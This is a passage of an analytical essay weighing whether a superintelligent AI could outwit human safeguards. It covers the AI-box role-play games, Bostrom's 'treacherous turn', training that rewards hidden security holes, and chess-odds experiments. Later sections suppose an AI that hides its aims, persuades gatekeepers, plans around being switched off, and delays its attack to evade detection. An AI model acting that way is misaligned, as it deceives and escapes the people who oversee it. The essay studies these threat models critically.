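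Yudkowsky proposed to test this by role-play. He would play the AI, and someone who was sure they could refuse to let him out would play the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if he failed to get out. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. The players agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, but he says he had followed the ones for the AI player in both games.

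Those rules forbid the AI player to offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count, because the decision has to be voluntary. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but needs no good reason to refuse release and may drop out of character. Within the story, the AI player decides how any test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can produce one, and both must treat it as real.

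Both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. In a later essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he reported playing three more games for thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the rules forbid the players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. He explains that sceptics who read a transcript would say they would not have been convinced, and that people who don't know what happened can't reassure themselves in this way. He has a point, since an argument may work on one person and look feeble to everybody else. But the secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the winning method would work on a trained guard, or whether it would persuade only someone playing a game. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have given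 in because a surprising result would make people take AI more seriously. The rules seem to exclude such appeals to the real world, but outsiders can't tell whether the players followed them.

Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a loss as gatekeeper. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and proposes changes to rules he found lacking. A commenter under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* claims never to have lost as gatekeeper. Another suggests deciding in advance to answer every offer with the same refusal, which would make the game a boring two hours. No one keeps a register of all the games, so the published ones may not be typical.

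It is unclear whether real gatekeepers would be easier or harder to persuade than players in the game. In the discussion *AI box role plays*, one participant argues that a real gatekeeper should be harder to persuade because the consequences would be real. Another replies that real consequences are also why a good enough promise could win over a real gatekeeper, while a player who only wants to win will ignore it. Real laboratories could also require several people to agree before releasing the AI. This would help greatly if each person had to be persuaded separately, but much less if one argument worked on all of them.

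The games are therefore weak evidence about how often a superintelligence would get out. Even if the gatekeepers had been chosen at random, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But if the reports are honest and the gatekeepers were sincere, a human opponent changed the minds of some people who had been certain that no text could.

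### Bostrom on confinement

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosophical book that did most to bring this debate to a wide audience, distinguishes two ways to confine a machine. Physical containment keeps it from acting on the world except through approved channels, and informational containment restricts what it can communicate through those channels.

He thinks isolation is worth having but gives reasons not to rely on it. A machine with no radio might still transmit by moving electrons through its own circuits in the right pattern, so its builders might want to enclose it in a metal cage that blocks the signal. Keeping the machine ignorant of the world may also fail, because it could learn a good deal about its makers from the design of its own code and hardware. The human gatekeeper is another weak point. A box that let nothing out would be safe but useless, and each channel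 added to make the machine more useful also gives it another possible way out.

Bostrom's most important contribution to the smarter-adversary argument is that good behaviour during testing can be almost no evidence that an AI is friendly. Suppose developers keep an AI in a box, observe that it behaves well for years and then release it. A friendly AI would behave well in the box, but so would a hostile one that understood its situation, because good behaviour is how it would get out. Bostrom calls the moment when such an AI stops cooperating the treacherous turn. In the earlier calculation about reviews, a test like this would have a very low *d*, the chance that a review finds a hole that is there.

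That conclusion requires the machine to know that it is being tested and to hide its aims without making a mistake. A less capable system may fail to do so, and then the developers do learn something from the test. Bostrom regards boxes as useful, but only as temporary, supporting measures. He argues that unless people mean to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they will eventually have to give it aims they are willing to see it pursue.

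### Would the AI be an adversary at all?

The argument's fourth step, that the adversary wants to use the hole, is the most disputed one in this debate because AI developers build the possible adversary as well as the safeguards against it. They might avoid the problem by building an AI that doesn't want to get past the safeguards.

Many people who expect trouble recommend what Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail instead of how it works. An example from AI concerns AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its makers would train it by controlling that signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that such an agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal from them. AIXI would come into conflict with its makers by maximising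 what they had told it to maximise, even though nobody had given it a hostile aim.

Yudkowsky generalised the point in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024), he writes that the danger comes more from optimisation than from having an enemy. Optimisation here means any process that searches hard for particular outcomes, and it can push a system into strange states that would otherwise occur only by rare accident. He also concedes that if a system has no way to misbehave, the opponent's greater intelligence makes no difference.

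The 2024 post illustrates this with an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly bred from insect populations that contained few adults. Some populations came to have fewer young or develop more slowly, the kind of restraint someone might have hoped for, but others kept their numbers down by eating more eggs and larvae. Wade faced no adversary, but his criterion could be satisfied in several ways, including one that few people would have wanted.

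The post admits that many readers find talk of strange forces unpersuasive, and offers a different argument. Developers who train an AI rely on assumptions, such as that the training data teach only good behaviour or that their checks would catch any bad behaviour. Unlike a lock, a true assumption cannot be broken. But a superintelligence would be better than its makers at learning what is true. If one of their assumptions is false, the system may discover that it is false, or learn things that follow from its being false, and the developers would then be safer with a system that learned less well. On this view, a developer who has reason to wish the system were less capable is in the same position as someone facing an adversary, whatever the system feels about anyone.

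In one of the post's examples, a programmer AI earns rewards for code that works and penalties for code with security holes. When it writes a program with a hole that its trainers can't detect, they give it the highest reward and so teach it to write such holes. An earlier post, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, suggests that even if dangerous material is deleted from the training data, a clever enough learner may be able to infer it from what is missing.

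The argument shows how training can go wrong without anyone intending harm, but it doesn't show that the resulting system would be malicious, since a system can find a hole without wanting to exploit it. A commenter under the 2024 post objects that a false assumption can also cause harm when the system is unaware of it, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. The commenter adds that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing, or even tell its makers.

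Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, rejects the comparison with computer security. Pope, an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, argues that developers training an AI to have good values usually face no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in their method. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time faces no such adaptation, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers during training, does not change to make the method fail next time.

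Pope agrees that some users of a finished AI will try to make it misbehave, but distinguishes these attacks from an attack by the AI itself. ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards forbidden topics so that it can break its own rules. People aren't perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. Pope thinks an AI that tries to avoid being corrupted is a much more realistic goal than one that nothing could corrupt. Pope also notes that few parents would use the methods of computer security to raise a child.

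The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Pope accepts that a badly trained AI could become an adversary, and that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating one. But Pope argues that a hostile AI that doesn't exist yet can't sabotage the training that would prevent it. Critics of Pope can grant that training is neutral and reply that it searches a huge number of possible systems for one that scores well. If few high-scoring systems have good aims, developers have to choose the data and the scoring rule very carefully, because a mistake will leave them facing an opponent.

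To support the forecast of disaster, Yudkowsky's side has to show that ordinary training errors would often produce an AI whose aims conflict seriously with ours, rather than one that is just rude or unreliable. It also has to show that its makers would fail to notice and correct this in time. AIXI and Wade's insects make such errors easy to imagine, but they don't show how common the errors would be in the systems that companies build.

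Pope's side has to show that training would still reliably shape a system's aims once the system could do things its trainers can't judge, as in the example of the hidden security hole. Parents have not had to solve this problem with a child far more capable than themselves. Also, if training failed 1% of the time, a hundred independently trained systems would probably include at least one bad one. It would still be unclear how much harm one bad system could do among ninety-nine good ones.

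The fourth step could also hold even if Pope is right about training, because the adversary could be a person using an obedient superintelligence, and some people have hostile aims. Nielsen worries that such people would use one to find a recipe for ruin. He expects others to copy the ideas behind a safe system and remove its guardrails, as users did with early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

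### Would people still be able to intervene?

Another reply is that humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine before it could win. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reply from remarks by several public figures and call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would have good reason to preserve us because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips until the economy was fully automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off.

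Swoboda and colleagues take these remarks to imply that people would still control a series of decisions. They could refuse to build a superintelligence, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy, or to give a machine access to weapons of mass destruction. They could also switch the machine off. If each is a real opportunity to intervene, humans can prevent the disaster.

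Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would stop a superintelligence once it exists. By definition, it would far surpass people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on the financial markets and hack into weapons systems instead of relying on people for funds and access. It might also copy itself to many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

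This is the smarter-adversary argument again, with its usual gap. The definition makes it plausible that the machine would find whatever openings exist, but it doesn't show that every weapons system has an opening a hacker can reach, or that enough suitable computers would be available to hold the copies. Swoboda and colleagues establish that people shouldn't rely on these checkpoints, but their claim that a complete shutdown would be "nearly impossible" needs evidence about networks and hardware as well as intelligence.

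Yudkowsky often says that people must get the AI's aims right on the first attempt. One reader of Pope's post observed that the AI would also have to succeed on its first attack, because a failed one would alarm everybody. The reader granted that a very intelligent machine would choose its moment carefully, but noted that animals still sometimes kill people, even though people are cleverer.

Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence, when nobody yet has to outwit one. But this checkpoint works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it agrees to stop. New abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning, and researchers still understand little of how the models work inside. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful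 models, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that laboratories are unlikely to act more responsibly when the stakes are higher. That may be too pessimistic, because a company that ignores an open letter might behave differently after a frightening accident.

### The case for a halt

The clearest use of the argument to support a halt is also in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction from the later period when it would succeed if it tried. People can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas have to work in the later one, on the first try. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they compare the task to launching a space probe that nobody can retrieve, running a reactor whose processes outpace its operators, and securing a computer. Like an attacker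 on a network, a superintelligence might get around any constraint engineers placed on it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop advancing AI.

Several reviewers accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous but not that disaster is certain. Quirk agrees that it could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would choose to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers. He supports a halt anyway, because he thinks nobody should build such a machine whether the chance of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%. His position requires only the modest version of the argument and a judgement that the possible loss outweighs the benefits of going ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a modest version, saying that even readers who can't judge the whole case should see that a good outcome is not an easy prediction.

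Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), also worries about superintelligent AI but thinks the book fails to justify its certainty. In her view, the claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI that is less capable than people to AI that far exceeds them. She says the book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. If progress is more gradual, developers can learn from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and several competing AIs might improve over a number of years, giving people many chances to catch them misbehaving. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees.

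Each is partly right. Even if progress is slow, some system would be the first that could win, so the gap doesn't require a sudden jump. But the speed of progress affects how much people can learn before they reach the gap. With a jump, the last safe system might have very little in common with the first dangerous one. With gradual progress, tests on the last safe system would be much more informative, unless that system could already deceive people in the way Bostrom describes.

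Quirk and Collier disagree most about whether the exact degree of danger affects what people should do. For Quirk, any of his three probabilities is enough reason to stop. Collier answers that "details matter", because different accounts of the danger require different research and laws. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think such rules would wreck the world economy and could never be put into practice. Those organisations would have a strong case for continuing safety research if it could reduce a 10% risk to 1%, but the case for a halt is much stronger if research could only reduce a 99% risk to 98%.

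## Can greater resources make up for lower intelligence?

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. In titotal's account, Miles saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". But chess players begin with equal forces, whereas a new AI might begin with a few servers while its opponents had armies, power stations and the off-switch. In the formula P(win) = *h* × *f* × *w* × *m*, this difference affects *m*, the chance that the adversary has the means to win, which it could lack even if it saw how to do so.

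Chess players traditionally make up for a difference in skill by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. In 2023 titotal, who would win an estimated one in 1.3 million normal games against Stockfish, used odds to test Miles's comparison.

### One amateur against Stockfish

Players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points. titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played against it on the website Lichess at the strongest setting, which gave the program one second per move. The last column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval for each winning rate.

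| Stockfish starts without | titotal's lead in points | Games | titotal's wins | Plausible winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rook | 14% | about 50 | 1 | 0–11% |
| two bishops | 18% | 4 | 2 | 7–93% |
| the queen | 30% | 10 | 9 | 55–100% |

His method was to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen, he had 39 points of material against 30. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50% instead of 30%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces with which to set traps. He estimated that a player would need a rating of about 3900 to do as well against Stockfish at full strength, which made the extra queen worth some 2,800 rating points to him.

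An extra rook helped him much less, because a rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful only late in the game. Until then he was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time he could use the rook he had usually lost most of his lead. It took him about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. He also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all.

These are one person's results from a small number of games. Four games are far too few to tell whether two bishops are enough. He also kept playing at rook odds until he won, which tends to make a winning rate of one in 50 too high. The queen-odds result is firmer, because even the low end of its range is hundreds of thousands of times higher than his chance of winning an equal game.

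titotal drew a limited conclusion. Anyone who thinks that superior intelligence obviously beats any advantage in resources should also have thought that Stockfish would obviously beat him without its queen, and it didn't. He did not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI. He thought it would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have often beaten much larger armies, and the real world offers secrets, betrayals and new inventions that chess does not. On the other hand, if people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on humans for electricity. He added that a less intelligent AI under human control might be able to defeat a more intelligent one that had escaped.

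### An engine built to play from behind

Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses its moves on the assumption that the other player will find the best reply, which is sensible in an equal game between strong players. But when a program is a queen down against an amateur, its best chance is often a trap that an expert would avoid, and Stockfish rejects such traps because the best reply defeats them. Its developers had also tuned it on ordinary games, and it had little or no practice at starting without a queen. Similarly, titotal had suspected that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing positions that an amateur like him would find difficult.

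The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, have since built versions for playing at odds. These versions model the opponent as just good enough to make the handicap fair, so they play for the mistakes such an opponent would make. By December 2025 they had played more than a million games online. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the version that starts without a queen. International masters are typically rated about 2400, so a player rated 1100 would have little hope with the same handicap that let titotal win nine games out of ten.

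Fast games favour a computer, so a match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 used a classical time limit. Each of the 19 human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and wins and draws earned prize money. Leela played at its usual fast pace on home computers with one graphics card each, and one of those computers handled up to 12 games at once. Each player had two games. Leela started without a rook against most players, but weaker players could get an advantage of two knights, reduced to one in the second round if they won the first.

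| Leela starts without | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Humans won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a rook | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| one knight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| two knights | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A computer crash caused one of the draws with two knights. The players who received a rook were rated from 1900 to 2463, averaging 2166 across their games. Leela scored about as well against them as a player rated 2321 would be expected to with a full set of pieces. With so few games, chance could have moved that figure by a hundred points or so in either direction. It may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

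For decades, chess players would have said that a master with an extra rook must beat any opponent. They understood the game very well but misjudged how large a lead was safe, because they had never met an opponent so good at recovering from such a position. This is a small example of the error at issue in the smarter-adversary argument. But the humans won five of those games and drew eight, so the extra rook was still valuable, and a large enough handicap would make Leela lose to any competent player.

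### Using an advantage

An advantage is worth more to someone who knows how to use it. As a child, titotal lost many chess games to his father even with an extra queen, because he kept giving pieces away. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a good club player and 50 to an average eight-year-old. Counting humanity's soldiers and power stations is therefore a poor way to judge its chances unless somebody can use them without serious mistakes.

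The Jerusalem games show that the weaker side must make very few mistakes to win. Leela Chess Zero reports that nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%, a score that Lichess calculates by comparing each move with a strong program's choice. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela would gradually reduce the human's lead until one serious error made the game close, and then win as the human made further small errors. The errors were rarely obvious, and a master with enough time could usually have seen the danger, but Leela kept the position so complicated that people eventually overlooked something.

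Time to think is also a resource. Leela has started without a rook in fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating was about 600 points lower in Jerusalem, where its opponents were much weaker but had far longer to think. A defender who can force an adversary to act slowly may gain as much as one who takes away its equipment.

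The humans who won in Jerusalem simplified into endgames they knew how to win, as titotal did to beat Stockfish. Defenders of a safeguard can try something similar, leaving a clever opponent fewer options by removing features they don't need, disconnecting machines and allowing only a few kinds of action. But they may overlook a connection in the simplified computer system, whereas chess players can see exactly what remains on the board.

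The weaker side also cannot count on its opponent's blind spots. In some chess positions, one player has many more pieces but no way to break through, and a beginner can see that the game is a draw. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows that Stockfish wrongly judges such a position to be winning, yet it is rated more than 800 points above the highest rating a human has reached. Its opponents can rarely steer a game into such a position. The post concludes that an AI could take control of the future while still failing at certain puzzles that people find easy. This is a fair warning against taking comfort in those failures, though a defender who could choose where to fight could make more use of a known weakness than a chess player can.

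The chess analogy also treats humanity as one player who moves all the pieces on its side. In a real conflict, the people who control power stations, armies and data centres might disagree about whether there was a threat, or hope to use the AI against one another.

### Cats, emus and Aztecs

Some critics cite animals as evidence that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was extremely intelligent but paralysed, so if the cat didn't want to go in, he could do nothing about it. Cegłowski thought the comparison fair because an AI would also start without a body and would have to talk others into helping. His second example is Einstein, who was physically strong and could try to push a cat into the carrier. But Einstein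 would then be relying on his muscles, and the cat might put up a good fight.

Cegłowski's third example is the Australian army's failed attempt to kill emus, which scattered and kept out of range. He tells the story as a joke, and the real operation was tiny. In 1932 the army sent a handful of soldiers with two machine guns against some 20,000 emus, and withdrew the soldiers within weeks. Farmers and hunters later killed far more birds for bounties. The episode shows that a small force with unsuitable weapons can fail against less intelligent opponents, but not that emus could have resisted Australia if the country had cared enough.

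The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in 2017. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* points out that Hawking could have paid someone to catch the cat. An AI with an internet connection could likewise trade shares, send emails, rent computers and hire freelancers. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, and a speaker can persuade or blackmail them with words alone.

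The possibility of hiring freelancers is a good answer to the claim that an AI without a body would be helpless. But the AI would need a source of money to pay them, and they could refuse the work or might tell someone else about a job that seemed odd. It would depend on such people until it controlled machines that could do the work.

MIRI responds to the example of the emus by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Mosquitoes are fast and lay thousands of eggs, but scientists have learned to release males with a gene that makes them father only sons. Those sons pass on the gene until there are too few females to sustain the population. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives the opposing example of snakes, which bite about five million people a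 year and kill around 100,000 of them despite having tiny brains. Less intelligent creatures can evidently do a great deal of harm to more intelligent ones, although snakes have not stopped people from building cities wherever they like.

The examples of rats and mosquitoes depend on people surviving all their failures and having centuries to learn from them. An AI whose first attack failed might not have that time, and the people it attacked would also learn from the encounter, far more than rats can.

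Defenders of the smarter-adversary argument often prefer examples in which both sides were human, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. If a few hundred men with better technology could defeat an empire, greater numbers may matter little.

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that the popular picture leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. The Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés for their own reasons, and tens of thousands of them took part in the final campaign. Spanish guns and steel did not decide the war by themselves. In June 1520 the Aztecs, who had known about the guns for months, drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed a large part of the force. Smallpox reached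 the city later that year and killed many people, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. Cortés returned in 1521 with his allies and took the weakened city after a siege of about three months.

The virus had no intelligence, and there is no reason to think that the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs. The Spaniards had inherited ships, steel and horses from a different set of societies. The conquest is therefore poor evidence for what intelligence can do without resources, but it does show how a small group can acquire resources. Cortés's war was less like chess than like shogi, the Japanese form of the game, in which a captured piece joins the side that captured it. An AI that could exploit divisions among people, as he did, might turn part of humanity's advantage to its own use. But he would probably have failed if the peoples of central Mexico had united against him.

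### Where does human power come from?

Many introductions to AI risk argue that people dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something even more intelligent would dominate people. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts that intelligence explains this dominance. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made, stored and shared, and from the markets and institutions that let him use them. Grace adds that modern geniuses live much like everyone else.

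If this is right, people who imagine a slightly superhuman AI inventing irresistible weapons may be confusing one mind with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, joined it. An AI twice as clever as any person would not automatically have technology twice as good. If it worked for wages, it could buy a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone uses, though its wages might go to its owners.

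Grace also looks for signs that intelligence generally beats other advantages, and finds few. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but not enough to make them powerful. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace points out that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, in response to the possible objection that humans are too similar in ability for such comparisons to show much.

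Her examples mostly involve people who were not trying to take over anything, and all of these people live in societies where laws and other clever people limit what one person can do. The examples show that intelligence usually brings a modest reward within such a system. They are a less clear guide to a mind far outside the human range, which might be able to get around the system or change it.

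The number of minds may matter more than how clever each is. Replying to an earlier version of the point about lone geniuses, MIRI argued that a server farm might run an Einstein on every circuit board, rather than one colossal Einstein. Each would start with all recorded knowledge and share new skills with the others immediately. Adding another would require only hardware and a copy of the software. This could give an AI the kind of collective power that Grace sees in human societies.

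Grace accepts much of this. She expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. She says that a set of systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations could probably take over, but that a set whose combined ability only slightly exceeded von Neumann's probably could not. She thinks the usual argument leaves open the factual questions of how much mental work AI systems will do and how much of that work they will direct towards seizing power. People would also have AI tools of their own, so an independent AI would have to outperform people using those tools. She considers the danger a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

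In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, one participant extended the point about tools by arguing that an AI would have to be better than nearly all other agents, including other AI systems, to gain control of the world, and that specialists usually beat generalists in their specialty. Another participant replied that an unspecialised AI might overtake the best human specialists, given enough time. Chess offers some support for both views. Leela's developers trained a special version for odds games because the ordinary one did not play them well enough, but ordinary programs had overtaken every human specialist long before.

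In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel says he wouldn't worry even if someone built a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at everything people do. He argues that even a poor chess player would beat it if it had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a great human player with a 30-second head start would consistently win, because the machine's faster thinking wouldn't speed up its workers and factories. He compares world conquest to a game of StarCraft in which the machine starts with one worker and humanity's bases cover the entire map.

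The king-and-pawns example shows that some positions are lost however well one plays. But Hoel offers no test of his 30-second figure, and the Jerusalem results are a reason to distrust confident guesses about how large a lead is enough. He also argues that intelligence matters less as games become more complex, because prediction becomes harder and numbers begin to matter. Defenders of the smarter-adversary argument believe intelligence matters more in complex domains, because a clever player has more to exploit. In the Jerusalem games, complexity helped the cleverer side, which deliberately kept the position complicated.

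The weakest part of Hoel's comparison is its assumption that the smarter side starts with almost nothing. One reader of his essay pointed out that people who conquered large parts of the world, such as Genghis Khan and Alexander, started with considerable resources. Another doubted that an AI would have to start from nothing, since people might hand over more and more decisions to it because it made them well. By the time people regretted this, they would be the side with fewer resources.

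### Plans that need factories

Even a very clever adversary needs time to make things. Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, separates a "central system", which thinks, from the "peripheral systems" that let it affect the world, such as weapons, laboratories or a channel for sending messages. Stalin did not have a superhuman brain, but he commanded the Soviet security apparatus and used it to kill about a million people in two years. He could not have done this in Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus.

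Even if a machine became superintelligent within minutes and immediately thought of a perfect plan, the plan might require seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant virus, or transmitters every thousand feet across the globe. Somebody or something would have to produce them, which would take time. Sotos calls this delay a "vulnerability window", during which people could frustrate the plan. He recommends lengthening it by limiting what a newly intelligent machine would find already built. The United States has worked for decades to stop any unauthorised person from launching its nuclear weapons, but has connected food, water and power systems to the internet without comparable protection.

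Sotos also tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the dangers people already pose. If *N* people could each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, the time by which there is an even chance that civilisation has ended is

*T* = ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)).

If each of 3,000 biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year, *T* is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance as one biologist would shorten *T* by only 28 days.

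The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the machine is no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to about 50,000 extra biologists. This lowers *T* from 231 years to about 13. The formula can't settle whether superintelligence is unimportant, because the answer depends on the annual risk from the machine, which nobody has measured. His advice to secure laboratories and weapons doesn't depend on that risk, because it would help against both hostile people and hostile machines.

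The need for physical equipment is less reassuring if an adversary could take over working factories or weapons instead of building its own. A plan that involved only theft or persuasion might need very little equipment.

### An adversary that waits

Unlike a stronger chess player who starts without a queen, a real adversary could hide its position and delay the contest until it had more resources. A reader of titotal's article replied that his scenario depends on people discovering a hostile AI early, whereas such an AI would hide until it was certain to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. On this view, comparing the two sides' initial resources is pointless because they wouldn't fight at the start.

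Idle Words quotes a passage by Bostrom in which weapons or tiny factories that a machine has secretly spread "burgeon forth simultaneously from every square meter of the globe". Nobody has shown that such factories are possible, but an AI could gather money, copies of itself or human allies instead. It could also do nothing unusual and wait for people to put it in charge of more things.

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles says he is sure to lose to a strong Go program, but only at Go. If he dislikes how it behaves, he can switch it off or change its goals, because the program deals only with the board. A general system that acts in the wider world can foresee being switched off and plan around it, as it would with any other move by an opponent. It might already have arranged for people not to use the off switch, which may be their greatest advantage.

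So Miles's comparison and titotal's experiment apply to different stages of a conflict, and the outcome depends on how early people notice a hostile AI. If they notice it while it still runs on a few machines that they control, they may hold something like a queen's advantage, but they may have none once it controls factories, weapons or loyal supporters.

The length of the preparations matters a great deal here. Let *q* be the chance that defenders notice the adversary in any given week, and suppose that the weeks are independent. The chance that it remains hidden for *n* weeks is

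P(hidden) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5%, a ten-week plan stays hidden about 60% of the time, but a year-long plan only 7% of the time. The delays Sotos describes would then be a strong protection. But if the adversary is careful enough to reduce *q* to 0.5%, a year-long plan has a 77% chance of staying hidden. The cleverness that helps an adversary find a hole could also help conceal it, and titotal's critic concluded that detecting deceit is "a battle of brains".

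That is only partly true, because many forms of detection do not require guessing what the adversary is thinking. A bank can discover a theft by counting its money, without knowing how the thief got in. People can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, record who rents computers, and check what a laboratory ships. A machine might falsify such records, but it would have to falsify every one that could expose it, and a meter with no network connection is hard to alter from a distance. These checks work best against plans that consume a lot of power, money or material. They would reveal little about an AI that did its assigned work well and had not yet done anything else.

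Waiting has drawbacks for the adversary too. While it hides, it must do what its owners want, and they may replace it with another system, change its goals or improve their methods of inspection. A rival AI might also act first. An adversary that expected to lose its chance might act before it was sure of winning. An early failure would give people the warning they needed, but they would have to act on it while they still controlled the machines.

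## What have AI systems found that careful people missed?

Most of the evidence so far comes from human attackers and board games. By 2026 AI systems had become good enough at finding security flaws in software to provide more direct evidence, since a flaw they find in a program that experts have reviewed for years is one that careful people missed.

But people can miss a hole for different reasons. Reviewers may have lacked the time to look in the right place. In a case of strong uncontainability, experts would not see why the attack worked even with the details in front of them. A useful test is whether experts could understand and repair the flaw once somebody showed it to them. If they could, the case supports the weaker form of the argument, that a more capable adversary will find things people overlooked, but not the claim that such an adversary would have strategies humans couldn't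 recognize.

### Old flaws in well-reviewed software

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it had not specifically trained to attack software. Its researchers asked copies of the model to look for security flaws in the code of widely used programs, starting each copy on a different file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the first month.

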